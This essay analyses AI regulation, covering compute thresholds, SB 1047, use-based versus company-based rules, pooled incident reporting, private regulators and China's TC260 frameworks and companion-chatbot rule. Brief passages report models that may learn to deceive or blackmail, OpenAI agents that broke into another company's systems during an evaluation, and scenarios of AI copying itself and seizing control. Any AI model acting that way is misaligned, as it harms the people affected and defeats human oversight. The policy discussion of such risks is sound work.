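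Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then related a model's capability *C* to the number of operations *F* used in training:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computation, and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's models, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

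Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today to reach some dangerous capability. If that requirement falls sixfold in a year, another developer could then reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations and would not need a licence. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. A different measure, based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gives a ninefold fall.

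| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fiftyfold | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²² |

Setting a lower threshold helps only briefly. At the sixfold rate, after about 15 months developers would need less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to reach the same capability.

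In 2026, a licensing law with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would not have applied to most new models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

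A fixed threshold can also catch too many models, because more companies can afford large training runs as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

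Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the licence is for. If they want to examine only the most advanced models, they should raise it as the frontier moves. If they want to control a particular danger, such as help with a virus, they should lower it as models need less compute to reach that capability. Lowering it sixfold a year would soon require universities and small firms to get licences, which would strengthen the objection about concentration.

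Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how new models score in standard tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and combining it with other measures. One candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on it. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in the abilities a licensing authority would worry about.

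### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closest of any American bill to turning these ideas into law, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the cost condition, so even a revised threshold would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train.

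Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who raised concerns.

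These duties resembled the conditions of a licence, but no official had to approve anything. The developer judged its own model and had up to 30 days after release to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue, mainly if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier version would have created a special state division for frontier models, but legislators removed it in August. If a developer wrongly judged its model safe, the state might have learned of the mistake only after the model's release.

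Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

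Later evidence on training computation supports Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. His preference for regulating by use is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because answering questions about biology is one of the basic functions he wanted to exempt.

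## The argument over what rules for single uses can catch, 2023 to 2026

Six months before Newsom's veto, two computer scientists at Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had published reasons for a similar view.

### The case for regulating uses

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or file. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reported from their own small tests that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may be ordinary; it might mention a project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could ensure that a model never wrote phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. The recipient's email provider, however, can scan the attachment and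 block links to known malicious sites.

They made a similar argument about propaganda. Research found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly truthful model to summarise news stories, then add the misleading context separately.

Tests before release can also give a false picture of how a product will perform. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A health regulator can find such a failure by comparing the tool's warnings with patients' records, and can judge how much harm a missed case does. An agency that tested AI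 models in general would probably have neither the records nor the medical knowledge.

Past incidents support this approach. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and described many incidents involving single-purpose systems. A law that covered only models above a high computing threshold would miss these systems. The incidents are good evidence for keeping rules on simple software but much weaker evidence against rules for frontier models, because they cannot include kinds of harm that have not happened yet.

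Regulators' ignorance is another reason to start with particular uses. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argued that ordinary risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. On this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns, and rules for particular uses suit that learning better than general ones. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser also want regulators to keep learning, but an example in their Regulatory Review article, *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), suggests a risk in relying on narrow rules. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. Regulators could have revised a rule about passengers' breathing every year without making boilers safer.

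Whether regulators have time to learn depends partly on how fast AI changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades because companies must first build products and people must change how they work. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, took a position between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit today's institutions. The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks and consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected.

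They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, for example, expert reviewers rejected the results. This gap is a reason to distrust general tests, but a test that measures the wrong thing can understate a danger as easily as overstate it.

Slow adoption of AI gives a hospital regulator time to prepare. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

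The two sides disagree less than some of their titles suggest. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions for a few kinds of content, such as sexual images of children, that a model should always refuse to produce. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. A review in the legal journal Jotwell pointed out that the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

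Rules for uses can also be expensive to follow. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other important services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. China's protections for delivery riders are less burdensome in this way because they apply only to companies that assign work by algorithm.

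It is harder to say which problems such rules would miss. That depends on who would notice a problem, how soon, and whether they would have the power to stop it.

### A fault shared by many products

In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers one faulty software update that crashed their computers. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks stopped processing transactions. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts the cost at more than $5 billion. The computers crashed at about the same time, so people quickly saw that the failures were connected.

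A flaw in an AI model could do damage that is harder to notice. If a model occasionally misreads dates, a hospital using it may give a patient the wrong appointment and a bank using it may miss a payment, and each would look like an ordinary mistake. More and more organisations are exposed to such flaws. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

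An invented example shows how hard the connection would be to spot. Suppose 20 sectors use products built on the same model, and a fault in that model causes an average of 0.5 incidents a month in each sector. Each sector has its own regulator, who investigates after three incidents in a month. If the incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, a formula that gives the probability of each count from the average alone. For an average of λ, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is:

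P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

A regulator does nothing after zero, one or two incidents, so the chance of an investigation in a given month is:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 regulators investigates is 1 − (1 − 0.0144)²⁰, or about 25 per cent. On average, the first investigation would open after four months, but the hospital regulator would take nearly six years to open one. The investigating regulator would have only three incidents from one sector to study, and might blame the product instead of the model inside it.

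Now suppose all 20 regulators send their reports to one office. It expects ten incidents a month from the fault, and the chance that it receives at least three is:

1 − e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50) ≈ 0.997

The office would almost certainly act in the first month. But real regulators also receive reports of incidents unrelated to the fault, and pooling adds those up too. If each sector averages 0.5 unrelated incidents a month, the office receives about ten a month even when the model works perfectly. With a threshold of three, it would open a needless investigation almost every month, so it has to raise the threshold.

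| Who investigates, and when | Chance in a month without the fault | Chance in a month with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sector's regulator, at 3 incidents | 1.4% | 8% |
| At least one of 20 regulators, each at 3 | 25% | 81% |
| Pooled office, at 3 | 99.7% | More than 99.9% |
| Pooled office, at 13 | 21% | 96% |
| Pooled office, at 18 | 1.4% | 70% |

Unrelated incidents push some sectors over the threshold while the fault is active, which makes the separate regulators look better. But these regulators would also open at least one needless investigation in a quarter of the months without the fault. A pooled office with a threshold of 13 would find the fault more often and have slightly fewer false alarms, but its advantage is much smaller than the first calculation suggested.

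The office could detect the fault far more reliably if every report named the model inside the product. Suppose a tenth of the unrelated incidents involve products built on the faulty model. The office would then expect one report a month about that model normally and 11 while the fault was active. If five reports triggered an alarm, the office would raise a false alarm in 0.4 per cent of normal months and catch the fault in 98 per cent of months when it was active. China's filing numbers could help identify the model, at least for public services.

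Pooling also helps when people report few of their incidents. If only one in five incidents caused by the fault reached the authorities, and there were no unrelated incidents, the chance that at least one of the 20 separate regulators saw three in a month would fall to 0.3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the pooled office. In practice, incidents often come in bursts, for instance when many customers ask about the same tax deadline, so a real office would need higher thresholds than these.

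A hospital regulator that finds a fault in an assistant can tell hospitals to stop using it, but usually only the developer can correct a model that it runs on its own servers. Many developers would do so voluntarily to keep their customers. If one refused and no authority could order it to comply, each of the 20 regulators would have to ban the model from its own sector.

### Small effects that add up

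Other harms never produce a clear incident. Suppose 200 employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, and the model slightly marks down people who have taken time off work. An employer that hires ten people a year could not tell the effect from chance. Many parents would lose interviews without knowing why.

An employment regulator could discover this by sending matched test applications to many employers, and could then order them to change their tools, but it would first have to suspect a problem. If landlords and lenders used the same model, even a good investigation by that regulator would reveal only part of the effect.

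China's protections for delivery riders show that officials can deal with accumulated harm within one industry, but the riders had an identifiable employer and a shared complaint, which made the pattern of harm easier to find.

Some effects do not belong to any sector. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. Because any photograph might now be AI-generated, for example, everyone has to learn new ways to judge whether a picture is real. No regulator is responsible for the time people spend on this or for the trust they lose. An essay in Lawfare called for a "structural perspective" on such risks, which are neither accidents nor misuse, and mentioned AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence.

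Officials would need regular surveys and data on how people use the models, but much of the usage data belongs to the developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists sharing this data with governments and the public among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility.

### Misuse by people whom no sector regulates

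A regulator can fine a bank or suspend a doctor, but fraudsters have no licence to suspend, and the police usually act after the crime. Ball asks what would happen if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under rules that cover only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud separately, at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent further frauds.

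Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and spread the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think these steps are harder than finding information, and they would put the defences there. In their 2026 essay, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These are application-specific rules for biology, and they would also work against an attacker who never used AI, which is a strong argument for adopting them whatever else a government does about models.

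Kapoor and Narayanan find a hopeful precedent in computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download many of them free. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. But the two authors do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

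Resilience also requires more from government than restricting a few companies does. Legislatures have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn thousands of local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. Until the outside defences exist, the extra safeguards that several developers added to their models in 2025 may have to provide some of the protection.

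An employee of the company that runs a model may be the first person able to notice misuse. An analyst there can examine hundreds of requests from one account, whereas the model has to respond to each request as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the leading critics of safety rules that focus on models, therefore suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. This duty would apply whatever the customer uses the model for.

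### Danger inside the developer

A rule for a product cannot apply until the product exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of a model's most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive people, may develop during training. Customers who later use the model have little chance of detecting these properties and may even be harmed by them, so it makes little sense to rely on users to prevent harms such as blackmail by the model.

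Companies also use their own models before the public can. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that deploys a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A financial regulator could deal with part of that risk, but it would have no authority if the same developer let an unreliable model train the next one or monitor its network for intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. The agents had no customers at the time for a sector regulator to protect.

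Other dangers come from security and management failures at the developer rather than from a model's behaviour. A spy could steal the method for training a powerful system, a disloyal employee could sabotage safety equipment, or executives could quietly abolish the committee that reviews dangerous work. Employees are the most likely to notice. Unless they speak up or the company has a duty to report, officials may learn nothing until after the damage is done.

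Governments might still find this work hard to supervise. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution considers regulation of domestic AI applications broadly feasible and notes that it is already under way. He expects traditional regulation to be much weaker for frontier development around the world, partly because governments cannot readily verify what developers are doing. An official can inspect a hiring tool in use, but would need access to a laboratory to learn what it has left out of its report.

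### Altered open weights

When someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, no company monitors how it is used. A health regulator might find the model if someone sold it as a medical chatbot, but the first sign of private misuse would often be an attack.

*AI Security Policy* concludes that nobody can practicably prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can turn to open models, and that policy must also address the effects of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. If so, restricting the leading companies would delay misuse by only a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the powers a government would need for a longer delay, including control over open models and perhaps over access to hosted ones, would keep growing. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is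 the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts much of the worry about mass-casualty attacks but thinks a strict attempt to stop dangerous models from spreading would fail and damage freedom.

A few months can still be useful, because software companies could repair flaws that a new model had found and DNA suppliers could improve their screening. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise treat society's adaptation to AI as a complement to controlling what models can do.

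Whether to publish an open model is the last decision anyone can enforce against its original developer. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their additional risks in 2025, but that this could change with later models. If it did, someone would have to decide whether to allow publication, and a bank or hospital regulator has neither the knowledge nor the authority to do so.

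### What shared reports can repair

Pooled reporting would help with all five problems, but it would come close to solving only one.

| Problem | What pooled reports add | Power needed to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A fault shared by many products | They reveal the common cause, especially if they name the model | Authority to make the developer correct the model |
| Small effects that add up | Little, because people do not report what they cannot notice | Authority to test products and obtain usage data |
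| Misuse by people outside regulated sectors | They connect repeated frauds and attacks | Police powers, and duties on companies that host models |
| Danger inside the developer | Early warning, if developers must report near misses | Authority to inspect the developer and stop dangerous work |
| Altered open weights | They warn other possible victims | Authority over publication; afterwards, only outside defences |

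An AI incident office that received reports only from hospitals, banks and schools would lack the kind of reports on small disruptions that American nuclear operators shared. Even if sector regulators revised their rules every month, they might still not learn of near misses inside AI laboratories.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Dean Ball wrote a paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. It proposes a law that applies to large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

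Ball and Ramakrishnan chose to measure a developer's spending because they think measures of individual models go out of date too quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. But a large developer remains large whether its next advance comes from training or from using more computation on each question.

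They compare AI developers with banks instead of drug companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and AI developers likewise must constantly defend their systems against attack. A regulator could require reports regularly and before any major decision likely to add dangerous capabilities, without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

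A spending threshold also removes one incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If the law applied only after a company found such a capability, the company could escape its duties by not looking. A company above the threshold is covered whether or not it looks, although it may still prefer not to find bad news.

This approach works best against dangers inside the developer. A law could cover theft, disloyal staff, internal use of models and changes to a company's safety committees, none of which depends on a product. It would also give the pooled office in the invented example one company to contact about a shared fault. It could require companies to monitor their customers for misuse or supply usage data. Officials would still need incident reports from hospitals and banks, because a developer cannot see everything that happens after a customer gets an answer.

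The proposal specifies who must obey the law but leaves most of their duties open. The mildest version would require companies to disclose their tests and significant risks. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for dangerous decisions. The strictest would have inspectors supervise laboratories as closely as nuclear plants. Disclosure alone would not give officials the power to stop a dangerous project, because a company could publish its report and then go ahead.

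One objection is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any attempt to do this would be obvious. Their reply seems right for the current leading developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take another weakness more seriously, which is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Suppose a capability costs $600 million to develop this year, and the computation it requires falls to a sixth by next year, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. If costs fell at the same rate, another company could develop it next year for $100 million and remain far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for developers behind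 the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in stronger infrastructure, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's position. Open weights from a small or foreign developer would escape a law based on spending, just as they escape a licence.

### Private regulators

Ball's own framework relies on private organisations to check developers. The government would authorise several of these organisations, and a developer could choose to join one. The organisation would certify the developer if it met a heightened standard of care, and certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The organisations would compete on cost, technical standards and inspection methods.

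Ball doubts that a government agency could keep up. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has lacked money and modern computer systems even though both parties often support its work. Private bodies could attract philanthropic money and adopt new technology sooner. They could also pass safety information between rival companies that fear antitrust trouble if they exchange it directly. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share such information.

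The plan has some features of experimentalist regulation, since different organisations would try different methods towards a common aim. It also has something like a penalty default, because a developer that stays out faces ordinary lawsuits, which are expensive and hard to predict. But few developers will pay for certification unless they expect courts to hold them responsible for their customers' crimes, since the protection is otherwise worth little. If courts do often hold developers responsible, certification takes away a claim that fraud victims would have had, and they can sue only the fraudster.

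Competition creates another risk, because a certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the government would review each certifier's licence periodically but place few other limits on its methods. The nuclear industry's INPO avoided a race to the bottom because it had no competitors.

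A 2026 proposal described in Lawfare is closer to that model. All frontier developers would have to obey a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law, and they could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Executive branch officials were already considering such a body. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses as a precedent the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself. Cato regards loss of control and biological risks from frontier AI as real and thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

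Compulsory membership would stop developers from avoiding inspection or choosing the easiest inspector. But with so few members, one or two companies could dominate the organisation. Lawfare argues that carefully designing the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency could reduce this danger. The members would also be direct rivals who guard their training methods, as oil drillers guard new equipment.

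The developers' record gives some reason to doubt that they would restrain themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reports that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. No outside standard stopped them from doing so. A private body for AI would therefore need the backing of a public agency with power over laboratories, as INPO needed the NRC to close Peach Bottom.

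## China turns to frontier risks and debates a comprehensive law, 2024 to 2026

The CAC, a Chinese public agency, can keep a chatbot off the market, but the tests used in its filing procedure did not require any questions about building weapons or evading human control. TC260 included those dangers in a separate series, its AI Safety Governance Frameworks. It has published one every September since 2024 and reached version 3.0 in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. During the same years, the CAC kept writing rules for individual uses of AI, and legal scholars debated whether China needed one law covering all AI.

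### Two frameworks compared

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) pairs a long list of risks with technical measures. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. It also wanted them to remove features that people might abuse and to better trace a system's end users.

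TC260 also described a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. A table at the end of the document lists only one technical measure for this risk, effective emergency controls for AI used in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. This measure does not clearly cover a laboratory testing an unreleased model.

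The first framework treated open models mainly as a benefit. TC260 encouraged open-source release to strengthen China's supply chain, and came closest to a warning in a short item about security flaws spreading from a foundation model to the models built on it.

The second version came out on 15 September 2025. According to China Daily (2025), its preface attributed the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including models that reason at length and small open models that almost anyone can run. Sheehan and Singer report that the CAC guided the work and that Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories contributed.

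| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill needed; keep sensitive data out of training and trace end users | Extremists could get the knowledge through AI that retrieves documents; keep sensitive data out of training |
| Open weights | Flaws spread when developers reuse a model; open-source release is encouraged | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models"; assess more carefully how flaws spread |
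| Loss of control | AI might copy itself and seize control; emergency controls in key sectors | Humans keep the final decision at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations |
| Grading | Register systems above an unspecified level of computing and reasoning capacity | Five levels of risk, based on the use, the system's intelligence and the scale of deployment |

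The discussion of risks improved more than the countermeasures did. The main measure against weapons does not address retrieval, the route the drafters had just described. A model that uses retrieval searches outside documents while it answers a question, so removing passages about nerve agents from its training data would not stop it from finding them. The measure for open models, assessing how flaws spread, may protect a hospital that unknowingly builds on a defective model, but it does nothing about a criminal who deliberately removes the safeguards. Sheehan and Singer call this countermeasure unsatisfying, though they consider the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights.

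The drafters made more progress on loss of control. They listed human control first in a new appendix of principles, and a circuit breaker is at least something that engineers can build and inspectors can test. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important changes.

In 2024, TC260 gave developers ten guidelines, including protecting the training environment, testing regularly for safety, writing detailed test reports and keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a product. None of the ten mentioned weapons or self-replication, so a developer could have followed them all without testing for either. The second framework replaced this list with guidance for each stage of a system's life, from research to everyday use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging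 AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in it and compares the change to turning a declaration into an instruction manual.

The first version contained the idea closest to the American licensing proposals. TC260 suggested registering AI systems that reached an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and requiring them to have safety protections from the design stage onwards. Such a registry would have covered frontier models based on their capabilities, regardless of the products that used them.

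Neither framework is binding. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the first as helpful but non-binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the second to a voluntary risk framework from an American standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

### Which ideas became rules

By January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. TC260's proposals have since had very different outcomes.

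Labeling of AI-generated content progressed fastest. TC260's framework called for labels in 2024, and the relevant standards were in force by the autumn of 2025. The framework was only partly responsible, because the CAC had required some form of labeling since 2019.

Emergency planning also moved quickly. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. TC260 published emergency response guidelines that September.

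The guidelines, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade each on a four-level scale. A company should monitor its service, suspend or retrain it when something goes wrong, notify regulators of significant incidents, and revise its plans afterwards. A chatbot that explains hacking techniques counts as a content incident, but the guidelines mention neither other dangerous misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, nor loss of control. They are also written for companies that provide services, so they contain little about what a laboratory should report if its unreleased model copies itself during a test.

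In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect on 1 January 2026 and commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it creates no new duty for developers. It may prove more useful when China writes further AI rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the article gives future rules a basis in statute, which ranks above CAC regulations.

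The first framework had also called for better ethics reviews. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued binding measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. Experts must also review some high-risk projects. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

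Unlike rules for products, these measures apply to research inside the laboratory. Their effect there depends on the reviewers. A company may use its own committee, whose members work for the people proposing the project, or pay an outside centre to do the review. Two standards bodies planned to specify how reviewers should assess risks. Without such standards, a committee could approve a dangerous project after discussing only privacy and bias.

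Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard for grading AI risks. It hoped that regulators in each sector would adapt the grades to their own fields. In 2026 it published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the report deals with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

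The warnings about weapons had the least effect. The national standard for chatbots, finished seven months after the first framework, contained no test for knowledge about weapons. The CAC also did not adopt the threshold for computing and reasoning capacity, and its rule on AI companions measures a service's size by the number of users instead.

### The rule on AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, lover or relative. Users choose its name and personality, and some talk to it every day for years. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) estimates the Chinese market at about 50 billion yuan (€6.4 billion) in 2025. In a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20 per cent showed signs of dependence on AI. An 84-year-old woman in Hubei province fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and wrote it love letters by hand.

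In December 2025 the CAC published a draft rule on such services. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All human-like AI | Only services that offer continuous emotional interaction; tutoring and work assistants without it are exempt (Article 2) |
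| A user at risk of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
| Children | One mode for all minors | Different modes for different ages, parental consent under 14, and no virtual partners or relatives for any minor (Article 14) |

The earlier crisis duty, which required a human to take over the conversation, would have been hard to meet at scale. ByteDance's Doubao, a general assistant that also offered companions, has about 345 million users a month. If one user in 10,000 reached a crisis in a given month, the company would need staff for 34,500 conversations, or more than 1,100 a day. Concordia AI had expected the CAC to drop such requirements. The final duty is cheaper, but it depends on users having named someone to call, and a trained person might calm someone whom an automatic message would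 not.

By contrast, the CAC strengthened protections for children. In 2023 it had softened most of the generative AI rule for the industry's sake. This time it considered companies' objections separately from children's interests, relaxing duties that were impractical and tightening others where the harm was best documented.

The rule also restored some of the protection against addiction that the CAC had dropped for adults in its final 2023 rule on generative AI. Providers may not flatter users excessively or encourage emotional dependence. They must warn anyone who seems addicted, give every user a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without coaxing them to stay. The CAC had learned over three years which adults needed protection and from what, so it could write a much more precise duty than the earlier one.

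Many of the rule's mechanisms were familiar from earlier regulations. A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores help enforce the rule. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, as in the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, and can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

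Companies responded by closing or moving their companion services. Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qianwen ended its own on the day the rule took effect. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Some users mourned companions modelled on dead relatives, and some parents were relieved. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes some of the closures as suspensions pending review, so a few of these services may return.

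Enforcement at Maoxiang looks less impressive. Its privacy policy says only that it "may" verify a user's age, and children can borrow an adult's identity number. The rule also does not explain exactly when a friendly assistant becomes a companion. Companies have had to decide that themselves, and closing a feature is one way to avoid misclassifying it.

The companion rule is China's best example of iterative regulation. Officials noticed a harm that earlier rules had handled poorly, published a remedy, listened to objections, and then tightened some provisions and loosened others. A law about large models would probably have missed the problem. Roeingh notes that companions usually run on models too small to trigger the European duties based on training computation. The European Commission did not propose specific duties for companions used by children until September 2026.

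The rule's narrow scope also limits what it can do about frontier risk. It exempts assistants for work and scientific research that do not involve sustained emotional interaction, and someone seeking help with a virus is more likely to use one of those than a companion chatbot. The CAC next turned to digital avatars, an even narrower subject, and published a draft in April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

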